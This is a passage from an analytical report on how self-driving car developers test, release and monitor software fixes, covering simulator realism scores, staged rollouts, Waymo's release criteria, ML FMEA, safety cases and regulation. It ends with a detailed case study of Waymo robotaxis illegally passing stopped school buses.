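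Overall agreement between simulated and real pass/fail results can be misleading too. Suppose engineers run 1,000 scenarios both on a test track and in simulation, and the car fails 20 on the track. The simulator reproduces 12 of those failures and reports 18 others that did not occur on the track. It agrees with the track in 97.4% of scenarios but misses 40% of the real failures. A simulator that never reported a failure would agree in 98%. Reviewers therefore need both the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces and the share of its reported failures that are real.

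Waabi, a self-driving truck company, published a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator in March 2025. Urtasun, its chief executive, describes how the company recreates a recorded scene, runs the same driving software in the simulator, and compares the simulated truck's path with the real one. The score is

(1 − average relative distance) × 100

Comparing the same scene in simulation and the real world is better than comparing overall statistics. As Urtasun points out, a simulator could produce the right number of hard stops for the wrong reasons, such as imaginary pedestrians instead of scraps of tyre. But the score measures how closely the paths match, not the share of failures that the simulator reproduces or the probability that a safety verdict is correct.

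In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun says the simulator can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres when the truck travels 30 metres. Waabi restarts the comparison about every 20 seconds, in which time a truck moving at 30 metres per second covers 600 metres. If the error grew in proportion to distance, it would reach two metres by then. A sideways error of that size could put the truck in another lane, though the same error along an empty road may not matter.

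An average can also hide a few large errors. If 999 scenes scored 99.8% and one scored zero, the average would still be 99.7%. Urtasun's five examples, mostly lane changes and merges, score between 99.0% and 99.8%, but her post includes no separate score for crashes or near misses. In TTNews, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the self-driving company Wayve, also called the match strong but said its significance was unclear without technical details. The score is good evidence that the simulator can reproduce the recorded driving Waabi tested. Using the simulator to approve a fix for a rare failure would require paired tests of that failure, including cases where the real truck did badly.

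### Shadow mode, staged release and field monitoring

Reviewers use shadow mode to examine moments when the new version would have acted differently from the one driving the car, especially when only one would have braked. Shadow mode also shows whether the new version runs fast enough on the car's computer, but not how it would recover from its own mistakes.

Rare classes take a long time to test this way. In the ranking example, cars met pedestrians stepping out from behind vans 500 times per 100 million miles. Observing 300 encounters takes about 60 million miles, or nearly four months for a fleet that drives 550,000 miles a day. If only 5% of that fleet had the new version, it would take about six years. A release of that size is much better at exposing common regressions. If the new version caused a serious new problem once every 10,000 miles on average, 5% of the fleet would have a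 94% chance of encountering it on the first day.

Reviewers can use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand. After 300,000 miles without a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one per 100,000 miles. At that rate, we would expect up to ten serious failures in the next million miles, but only one in the next 100,000. If each stage is a third as long as all the clean driving so far, the upper bound on expected failures per stage stays at one. Going from 300,000 to three million miles would then take about eight stages. The company still has to decide whether one expected failure is acceptable, and it may not be if the failure could be fatal.

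Field monitoring compares the results with the prediction the company relied on to approve the release, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes. The company should write down that prediction and a stopping rule before release. If it correctly predicts one minor failure per million miles, the chance of four or more in the first million is only about 2%, so four could trigger a return to the old version. One severe failure may be reason enough to stop. Temporary operating limits should stay in place until the evidence supports removing them, because returning to the old version would bring back the original failure.

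Monitoring has to continue after full release because a fix can leave failures that earlier tests missed. For example, Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses illegally after an update meant to prevent it.

### Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria

Waymo has described in unusual detail how it decides whether to release a new version. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before it makes safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces new vehicles.

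| Criterion | What reviewers assess |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible and harmful an attack would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that haven't |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that others start, compared with a reference model of good driving |
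| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles by severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores on groups of test scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Results involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists across all criteria |
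| High-severity assessment | Coverage of situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each reported software fault |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring can detect new risks and suspend service if necessary |

Most collision-avoidance testing happens in simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo runs candidate software through a set of scenarios for the operating domain and combines the results for collisions and serious injuries. Reviewers also examine how the scenarios differ from those used for earlier releases. Favarò and colleagues say that minimum scores apply to groups of scenarios. Within a group, improvements in some scenarios could offset regressions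 in others, so reviewers still need to compare results case by case even when the group passes.

Three levels of staff at Waymo take part in deciding whether to release a candidate. The specialist responsible for each assessment method proposes targets and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or rejects both the targets and the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a standard after seeing a disappointing result.

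The board also decides how to release the software. It can restrict the operating domain, introduce the new version gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and divide the permitted miles among cities. For instance, it could allow fewer miles in a city with heavier rain until the company has more evidence there.

The final decision depends on judgement, because Favarò and colleagues do not think all risks can yet be added up into a single number. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event can block a release and has done so. This flexibility lets the board consider a serious problem even if it barely changes an average. It also makes the process hard for outsiders to check, because the paper gives no numerical thresholds and all three levels of decision-makers work for Waymo.

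### How independent is Waymo's critic?

In its August 2026 post, Waymo warns that without a good critic, its driving model risks "grading its own homework". But the critic, the driving model and the simulator all share a foundation model, which Waymo adapts to each task before training smaller versions for regular use. Separate training may help the critic detect the driving model's mistakes, but both could still miss the same problems because of their shared origin.

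Suppose the driving model makes a serious mistake in one scene in 10,000, and the critic misses 10% of mistakes. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the mistake, one mistake per 100,000 scenes goes undetected. Now suppose half of the mistakes come from a flaw in the shared model, and the critic misses 90% of those but still 10% of the rest. It then misses half of all mistakes, or one per 20,000 scenes, which is five times as many. Testing the critic on artificial driving errors could still give a miss rate of 10%, because those errors don't come from the shared flaw.

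The simulator may add to the problem. If the foundation model represents a road worker's hand-held stop sign poorly, the simulator may generate unrealistic signs, the car may respond badly to real ones, and the critic may not flag the error. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, objects to using simulated data both to build and to validate these models of the world. In the same article, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, asks where the ground truth comes from when "AI [is] talking to AI".

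One of Waymo's safeguards is a separate validation system on the car, which checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block unsafe ones. This protects against many planning errors but may be less effective against perception errors because, according to Waymo's December 2025 post, the foundation model also produces signals for validating paths. If those signals omit a pedestrian, the validation system may not block a path that would hit her.

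People provide a more independent check. Riders and local communities report problems, specialists examine the test results, and the Safety Board decides whether to release. According to Favarò and colleagues, the team that writes the safety case is independent of the people who developed or carried out the safety methods, and another internal reviewer checks the team's work for bias. These people can question the critic's results, but they can investigate a silent failure only if they learn of it from another source.

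Waymo's crash record also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the shared model. The company told Axios that over 127 million driverless miles, its cars had about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence that shared blind spots haven't made the cars more dangerous overall than human drivers. It is much weaker evidence that a particular fix worked, because a rare failure hardly affects the total and an illegal pass without a collision isn't counted as a crash.

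Waymo could test the critic's independence more directly by running it on failures that riders, police or roadside cameras found, and publishing the share it caught. It could also have people review a random sample of drives, or compare the critic with another developer's model trained on different data. Waymo reports no such test in either post.

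## Repurposing solved failures as tests, monitors and safety evidence

After repairing a failure, developers can reuse the recordings, corrected labels, description of the condition and test results in several ways.

| Reuse | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Permanent regression test | A replayable recording and a pass criterion |
| Family of simulated variations | Positions, speeds and road layout, and a simulator that reproduces the original failure |
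| Onboard monitor | A sign of the condition that the car can detect in time, and a safe response |
| New trigger | Labelled examples of the condition, including encounters that the car handled well |
| Training data for another vehicle or sensor set | Raw sensor data, calibration, and object positions in metres |

### Regression tests and simulated variations

Engineers should first run a new regression test on the software version that had the failure. If that version passes, the test can't show whether the failure has come back. The pass criterion should follow from the requirement, such as stopping at least a metre from a pedestrian. If the test instead requires the exact path taken by the repaired version, a later version that brakes sooner will fail despite being safer.

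Some failures occur in only some runs, for instance because processing time varies slightly. If a version fails in 5% of runs, engineers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A recording tests one combination of conditions, but engineers can vary those conditions in simulation. Suppose a car was travelling at 40 km/h at dusk when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van 20 metres ahead. Engineers rebuild the scene with five speeds, six distances (10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40 metres) and four kinds of lighting (day, dusk, night with street lamps and night without). This gives 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 cases.

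Braking can prevent a collision in some of them, but not every one. If the car reacts in half a second and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, its stopping distance in metres is 0.5v + v²/14, where v is its initial speed in metres per second.

| Speed when the pedestrian appears | Stopping distance | Distances at which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5.0 m | All six |
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | All six |
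| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | Five |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | Three |
| 60 km/h | 28.2 m | Two |

Braking is enough to avoid a collision in 22 of the 30 combinations of speed and distance, or 88 of the 120 cases. In the other 32 cases, engineers can compare impact speeds instead. At 50 km/h and a distance of 20 metres, a car that reacts in half a second hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h, while one that takes a full second hits her at 37 km/h.

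In these cases, the car may also have been driving too fast past a van. To test this, engineers can start a second set of simulations several seconds earlier and let the planner choose its own speed. The simulated pedestrian should step out when the car reaches the set distance, not at a fixed time, because otherwise a car that slows down early never faces the intended situation.

Adding a matching case in which the pedestrian stays on the pavement doubles the grid from 120 to 240 tests and shows whether the car brakes needlessly. Three walking speeds and three kinds of weather would raise the total to 2,160. Adding cases near the point where the result changes is often more useful. If the car passes at 20 metres and fails at 15, tests at the distances in between show how much margin it has. All the variations share one street and one van, so they count as far fewer than 240 independent tests,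 and their results are only as reliable as the simulator.

A library of 50 failure classes with 240 cases each has 12,000 cases. At 20 seconds per case, running the library once takes 67 hours of simulated driving, which 100 machines simulating in real time can finish in 40 minutes. Most developers could run it for every release candidate.

### Monitors, triggers and other vehicles

An onboard monitor can act before the failure happens. For the van class, it could estimate how much of the pavement is hidden and limit the car's speed to match. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h cuts the stopping distance by more than six metres, whether or not the detector later finds the pedestrian quickly. This works because a parked van is easy to see, whereas a monitor that had to recognise the hidden pedestrian would probably share the detector's weakness.

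How a vehicle responds to a monitor's alarm has to depend on how many false alarms the monitor raises. In the ranking example, the fleet encountered one fallen motorcyclist per 100 million miles. A monitor for that class with one false alarm per 10,000 miles would raise 10,000 false alarms for each real encounter. Emergency braking at every alarm would be dangerous, but slowing gently while the sensors gather more information might be acceptable.

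*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) outlines how Siemens might combine monitoring and retraining for driverless trains. A train that detects a novel situation would switch to a safe state and send data to the developers for the next version. Stopping is often a reasonable safe state for a train, but a car that stops in a traffic lane can create a new hazard, so its monitor may need several possible responses.

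The examples collected for a repair can also train a new trigger. This trigger should save encounters with the condition even when the car handles them well, because a failure rate can't be calculated from failures alone. Three failures in a month could mean that the repair has stopped working or that the cars met far more vans than usual.

Other vehicles can reuse some of this material directly. Recorded object positions in metres work for testing another car's planner, but camera images depend on the lens, resolution and mounting. The pass criterion may also change. If a loaded truck brakes at only 4 m/s², it can stop in 15 of the 30 combinations of speed and distance, compared with 22 for the car. Applying the car's pass criterion to the truck would produce failures that no planner could avoid.

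### When old cases mislead

A sensor change can make an old perception test too hard or too easy. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away is 34 pixels high in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and 68 pixels high if the focal length is 2,000. Enlarging the old image doesn't add the missing detail, so the new system may miss a person in the recording whom it would detect on the road. A test that is too easy is more dangerous. If the new camera has more glare at night, the system can pass on clean images from the old camera but fail on the road.

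Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues point out in *Introducing The ML FMEA* that updating a sensor's firmware during development can make its new data inconsistent with its old data. Laws change too, so a test based on an old rule may reward driving that is now illegal.

Engineers should record which sensors, software interfaces and laws each test assumes. When one of these changes, they can rerun a sample of old cases with newly recorded or staged versions of the same scenes. If the results disagree, they should retire the old recording for that sensor set but keep the failure class and rebuild its tests, so that the suite still covers the known hazard.

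### Adding a failure class to the ML FMEA

A repair changes the product but may not change the process that produced the failure. If the training data lacked people behind vans because nobody requested them, the next request may omit people behind buses. Car engineers already use process failure mode and effects analysis (PFMEA) to find such weaknesses in factories. For each step of a process, a team lists what can go wrong, its causes and effects, and the controls that prevent it.

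Schmitt and colleagues, from the self-driving truck company Torc and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, adapted this method to machine learning. Their ML FMEA divides development into eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest it, validate it, preprocess it, train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it, and analyse feedback from operation. For each step, they list possible failures and known remedies. For example, a validation set derived from the training data can give false confidence, and the remedy is to collect an independent one.

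The team scores each entry for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the existing controls will probably miss the problem. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number. The row below uses the template's columns, with invented entries for the van class.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Collect data requests |
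| Guide word | Too little |
| Failure mode | Incomplete data request |
| Cause in the pipeline | The request covers pedestrians but not people hidden by parked vehicles |
| Effect on the vehicle | Late braking and a possible fatal collision |
| Current control | A perception engineer reads the request |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 10, 4, 7 |
| Risk priority number | 280 |
| Recommended action | Safety analysts check each request against a list of ways people can be hidden |
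| Owner | Head of data requirements |

If the action lowers occurrence to 2 and detection to 4, the number falls to 80. Severity stays at 10 because a better request doesn't make a collision less harmful.

The risk priority number is a poor basis for comparing rows. An uncomfortable-braking problem with scores of 4, 5 and 5, which multiply to 100, ranks above a possible death at 80. In 2019 the car industry's joint US and German handbook replaced the number with tables that give more weight to severity. Teams using the ML FMEA should do the same, or at least review every row with a high severity score.

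After a failure in the field, Schmitt and colleagues suggest going back through the template to find which step failed to prevent it, then updating the template. This is sensible, but they present no case in which it prevented a failure and leave a demonstration to future work. Some of their remedies also don't fit the failures. For example, when delays leave a model training on outdated data, they recommend checks for accuracy and completeness, which would not make the data arrive sooner.

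Abbaspour and colleagues note that the method can also miss failures that arise from a combination of causes. They recommend using it alongside methods such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to its causes. In the diagnosis example, 13 late-braking events needed corrections to both perception and prediction, and an analyst who examined one fault at a time could have judged both harmless.

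### ISO/PAS 8800 and evidence about datasets

Under ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, engineers specify and verify a dataset as they would a safety-related part. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe its dataset lifecycle as requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks whether the dataset meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. The specification also lists properties a dataset should have, including completeness, independence, representativeness and traceability.

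Abbaspour and colleagues want engineers to map each safety requirement for the AI system to requirements for the dataset. Their worked example starts with the dataset requirements, one of which is to have at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. Reviewers first check that this requirement is clear and traces back to a requirement for the AI system, and then test the dataset against it. A dataset with 11,000 images, of which 9,500 are annotated, fails the test, which shows that 1,500 images skipped the annotation step. The test result becomes part of the evidence about the dataset.

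The chain works only if each requirement is right. Another of their example requirements rejects pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden. A person whose head alone is visible above a van's bonnet is usually more hidden than that, so the dataset could pass verification because engineers had removed the people the car detects too late. Such a limit may be reasonable where labellers can't draw accurate boxes, but the safety analysis must then cover the excluded people in some other way.

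A chain for the van class could look like this, again with invented requirements.

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety requirement | The car fails in fewer than 0.5% of encounters |
| Dataset requirement | At least 600 test encounters from separate drives, 150 of them at night, including people up to 95% hidden |
| Dataset test | Count drives and night scenes; have two people measure how much of each pedestrian is hidden |
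| Dataset evidence | A dated report that names the dataset version and lists every shortfall |
| Model evidence | No failures in the 600 encounters, with the model version named |

The number 600 comes from the rule of three, since 3/600 is 0.5%. With 1,000 encounters a year and a trigger that catches 80% of them, the fleet would need nine months to collect the set. Abbaspour and colleagues write that reviewers should check whether 10,000 images are statistically adequate, but they don't show the calculation.

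The last two rows need to stay separate. In the Qualcomm example, engineers find that shadows could lead to errors, generate dangerous shadow scenes and add them to the test data. This improves the dataset, but only test results could show that a model handles those scenes, and the paper gives none.

After retraining, the dataset report may remain valid, but engineers have to produce the model results again because the old ones do not apply to the new model.

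### When a failure contradicts the safety case

A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe in this city", into narrower claims supported by evidence. Zeller and colleagues propose drawing the case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram linking claims, arguments and evidence. Each stage of development adds evidence, and an independent assessor reviews the whole case before release.

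One confirmed failure refutes a claim that the hazard can't occur, but it is compatible with a claim that the car fails in fewer than 0.5% of encounters with pedestrians behind vans. Five failures in the first 200 encounters would be strong evidence against the second claim, because even a true rate of 0.5% would produce that many in only about one in 300 such samples.

The developer should then mark the claim as unsupported and decide whether the cars can keep driving under tighter limits. Next, it should explain why the earlier evidence did not reveal the failure. Suppose the 600 test encounters contained nobody more than 70% hidden. Claims about cyclists and children may rest on datasets with the same limit, so engineers have to re-examine those claims too, even if no cyclist or child has been involved in a failure.

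The developer may have to revise the hazard analysis, dataset requirement, operating domain and monitoring plan, because adding a new test result under the old claim is not enough. If engineers can't yet show that a repair works, they can narrow the claim, for instance to daytime driving, but only if the cars stop driving at night.

This work can delay repairs. Zeller and colleagues note that railway companies traditionally update safety-related software only every few months or years because reassessment takes so long. They want to automate much of the evidence gathering, with tests that run first in simulation, then on the real hardware, then in shadow mode, and finally with the software controlling the train. Their paper describes a plan and leaves several hard problems unsolved, such as generating test scenarios automatically from a description of the operating domain.

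### Records that an outsider can follow

Records of failures, tests and software versions should be linked so that an investigator can start with one failure and find the test that shows it was fixed, or start with the software in a car and find every known failure whose test it must pass.

| Record | What it should identify |
|---|---|
| Failure | Time, vehicle, software version, sensor calibration and original recording |
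| Failure class | Its definition, members and any disputed cases |
| Dataset | Version, file list, labelling instructions, and split between training and testing |
| Model | Version, starting model, training data, code and settings |
| Test | Test-set and simulator versions, pass criterion, and all results, including undecided ones |
| Decision | Who approved the release, which limits remain and which safety claim it affects |

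Version names alone are weak evidence, because someone can change a file without changing its name. A cryptographic hash solves this because it is a short code computed from the file's contents, so changing even one label changes the hash. An investigator can recompute the hash to confirm that the dataset is the one the developer tested.

An auditor can check the system by tracing a random sample of failures from start to finish. If all 20 failures in a sample have complete records, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the rest have gaps. One gap may be a clerical error, but several would undermine claims about repairs in general.

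Complete records still don't explain the model's behaviour. The National Academies committee notes that outcomes are difficult to trace to their causes because models and their training data are so large and complex. An auditor can confirm that engineers added 1,000 clips and that the failure rate then fell, but may not be able to tell which clips mattered. If privacy rules require the company to delete the original video, the hash still shows that a recording existed, but nobody can repeat the test without the video.

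### Three approaches to changes in service

Regulators have to let developers repair a learned system quickly without letting them test every update on the public. Three sets of rules involve the regulator at different points.

| | US vehicle recalls | UN rules for automated driving | US plans for medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | After the company identifies a safety defect | Before approval, then throughout service | Before the company makes the planned changes |
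| What the company provides | A description of the defect, its history and the remedy | A safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring reports | The planned changes, how it will test them and their likely risks |
| Main weakness | The failure reaches the road first | Much depends on the quality of audits and judgement | The company has to foresee the kind of change |

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve ordinary software updates in advance. Under 49 CFR Part 573, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists. The notice publicly describes the failure and the remedy, but it doesn't have to include results from a held-out failure set, which would help outsiders judge whether the remedy works. The five days start only when the company makes its determination, so a slow internal investigation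 can delay the notice.

The UN rules cover more of the loop. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the rules lists requirements for a safety management system, a credible test environment, a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on these than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the management system must undergo regular independent audits, both internal and external. Relying less on pass/fail tests suits machine learning, because a fixed set of official tests would soon leak into training, but it also gives an unskilled or lenient auditor more room to miss a problem.

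The UN's global rules for self-driving cars are not yet in force everywhere. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported their adoption on 24 June, and UN News (2026) described the monitoring that manufacturers must carry out. The rules are set out in two legal instruments. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for official approval of vehicles and was still a draft in a formal United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so in early December 2026 the objection period had almost two months left.

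The second is a global technical regulation under a separate treaty, to which the United States belongs. According to NHTSA's notice, each member country must start its own process for adopting such a regulation, in whole or in part, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. US companies therefore don't automatically have to follow it. In October, NHTSA presented an outline of possible further chapters on subjects including safety cases, data reporting and improvements after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

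Officials are also still working on how the UN rules treat failures in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April proposal from the European Commission that revises an explanatory text to connect monitoring and reporting with analysis and system updates. The proposal also removes the word "expected" to avoid implying an obligation. Commission proposals from October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles already specify operating data that manufacturers must report to the authorities.

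The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device before the company makes them. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI software in December 2024. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may need another review.

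For example, a company might plan to retrain software that finds lung tumours on images from new scanners, provided it still finds at least 95% of tumours in an independent test. The plan would not cover extending the software to diagnose heart disease. A similar plan for a robotaxi could cover retraining on new types of traffic cone, with fixed regression tests and a rule for returning to the old version. Such plans would be less useful for a failure that nobody had foreseen, such as a detector that misses people pushing bicycles because the automatic labels in its training data left them out. Regulators could use advance plans for routine repairs and require a separate review when a failure contradicts the safety case.

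### Sharing failures between companies

A small developer can go years without encountering a failure that a larger competitor has already fixed. At the rate in the ranking example, a fleet driving 10 million miles a year would encounter a fallen motorcyclist only once every ten years. Unless developers share information about failures, the small developer may first learn of the problem when one of its vehicles hits someone.

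Public research data does little to fill this gap. The National Academies committee found that the few public datasets for safety-critical systems cover only a handful of applications. It wants datasets divided into scenarios, each with an estimate of how severe the harm could be. Waymo's public collection records rare driving scenes rather than failures.

Companies have reasons not to share recordings of failures. A recording can reveal where the sensors are weak, how the planner makes decisions and who was on the street. It may also become evidence in a lawsuit. If sharing makes a careful company look worse than one that reports little, companies have an incentive to put less effort into finding failures.

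Developers can reduce these drawbacks by sharing less than the full recording. A written description, such as "late braking for a person emerging from behind a parked van", gives other developers something to search for and reveals little about the software. A simulated scene with the road layout and everyone's movements is more useful, because each company can use it to test its own sensors and planner. It also leaves out faces and number plates, although an exact place and time could still identify someone. Raw sensor data reveals the most and is often the hardest to use for a company with different sensors.

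There is therefore a strong case for companies to share descriptions and simulated scenes of serious failures, though they can reasonably keep most raw recordings confidential. A regulator or other neutral body could collect the details and remove the company's name before publication, much as NASA does with voluntary reports of aviation incidents. The body should keep some variations of each scene private, because once developers have trained on the published ones, only the unpublished ones can be used to test whether their cars have learned to handle the hazard.

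## A failure followed through the loop: Waymo and stopped school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, which is a stop sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. All 50 states require other drivers to stop for these signals, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In the second half of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars illegally passed stopped buses more than two dozen times in Austin and Atlanta. Nobody has reported a collision or injury. Outsiders can follow the case closely because Waymo filed a recall, the Austin school district filmed the cars, and two federal agencies opened investigations.

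### How a new release exposed an old rule

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the defect to a software release of August 20, 2025. Cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The failure came from two parts of the software. An older feature keeps the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved to get out of the way.

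Waymo doesn't publish the predictions, but an invented example shows how an unchanged rule can start causing failures. Suppose a car moves off when the estimated chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle is above 50%. The old prediction method predicts that a stopped school bus will stay where it is, and estimates the chance at 20%. If the new method predicts that the bus will pull out soon and estimates the chance at 60%, the car moves off. Replay by substitution would show that either restoring the old prediction or changing the rule is enough to prevent the failure.

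The August release caused a regression that Waymo's review missed. A test of predictions alone might not have revealed it, because the new method could have been more accurate on average. A closed-loop test could have caught it if the simulation ran until the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo does not say in the recall report whether its regression suite included such a test.

### Who found the failure first

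Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On September 22, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The event drew no ticket, but Waymo's field monitoring caught it, and the company later identified it as the first known case of the defect. The collecting step therefore caught a failure within about a week of the broad release, although Waymo needed more cases before it recognised a failure class.

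People outside Waymo had evidence at about the same time. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a Waymo in Atlanta that came out of a side street on September 22, stopped beside a school bus and then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off. This may be the event that Waymo's monitoring caught, but Waymo doesn't say where that event happened. That month, the local television station WXIA-TV broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of the media coverage.

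The largest public set of cases came from Austin, where the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, software flags possible violations and sends the footage to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard weak cases. District police review the rest and mail a ticket to the vehicle's owner. This process is much like a trigger followed by a second filter, but it doesn't depend on the robotaxi's perception.

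Waymo owns its cars, so the tickets went to the company. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo had paid every ticket on time and therefore knew what its cars were doing. The payments show that someone at Waymo received the tickets, but they don't show when the engineers who analyse failures learned of them.

### The diagnosis covers only some of the cases

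In October, Waymo's engineers investigated an increase in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out. They found the conflict between the new predictions and the older feature and developed a software change. An increase implies that the cars had already been passing some of these buses, though some of the earlier passes may have been legal, since many states let drivers continue if a median separates them from the bus.

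Waymo linked 12 tickets to the defect, all for violations between September 25 and November 14. Austin alone recorded 19 violations between August 19 and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so at least seven are missing from Waymo's list. Some may have happened before the August release reached most cars. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), Atlanta's schools date their first cases to May, three months before the release that Waymo blames.

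The videos also show behaviour that the diagnosis doesn't explain. Waymo describes cars that slowed or stopped and then continued, but some cars in the Austin footage didn't stop at all, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman makes this one of his main criticisms in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, pointing out that many cars did not visibly slow down and that one stopped only when it was almost past the bus. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign.

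These observations suggest at least three failure classes. A car that waits and then leaves to clear the way has the problem Waymo diagnosed. A car that stops briefly, as if at a stop sign, may be following the wrong driving rule. A car that never slows may have failed to recognise the signals. Engineers could distinguish the three by replaying each event with correct objects and predictions, but Waymo has not published such an analysis. Koopman speculates that a move to end-to-end machine learning caused the failures, which the recall report neither confirms nor rules out.

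### The hotfix and what happened during its rollout

On October 30, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the change as a hotfix, outside the normal software schedule. Waymo installed it gradually across the fleet between November 5 and 17, finishing 56 days after the first known event.

After the hotfix, cars no longer prioritize clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus with active signals. Changing the rule was probably a better repair than restoring the old predictions, because it should also protect against similar prediction errors in the future. Waymo included other school bus improvements in the same release, which makes it harder to tell how much each change helped.

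The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the hotfix but doesn't give the number of test encounters or regressions. Even 300 independent tests without a failure would only support a failure rate below 1%. At a rate just under 1%, a fleet that meets 2,000 stopped buses a week could still pass almost 20 of them illegally each week.

Waymo wrote to the Austin district about the update on November 5. By the district's account, the company gave assurances that the software to resolve the issue was in place, although the rollout had only begun that day. In a November 20 letter, Austin ISD (2025) reported that five of its 19 violations had happened since November 5 and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working". Those five were weak evidence for that conclusion because they all happened by November 14, when some cars were still waiting for the hotfix, and the public documents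 don't identify which version each car was running.

Later violations are better evidence. The table combines the district's counts with the dates that local media and federal investigators reported.

| Period | Known violations in Austin | Software on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 4 | 14 | Earlier versions or the August release |
| November 5 to 17 | 5 | The August release or the hotfix |
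| November 18 to January 14 | 6 | The hotfix or a later version |
| January 15 to early March | 0 | The hotfix or a later version |
| March 25 | 1 | The hotfix or a later version |

The first violation after the rollout came on December 1. The bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute when the Waymo passed, according to a district statement in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. More violations followed on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12 and 14. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes the December 19 video, in which a Waymo slowed but didn't stop completely as an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

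Waymo's vehicles in Austin averaged about 1.5 violations a week from August 19 to November 17. They had six more from November 18 to January 14, or about 0.7 a week (1.1 excluding about three weeks of school holidays). A fall from 1.5 to 1.1 could easily be chance. The hotfix may have removed one cause, but these counts don't show a large improvement in its first two months.

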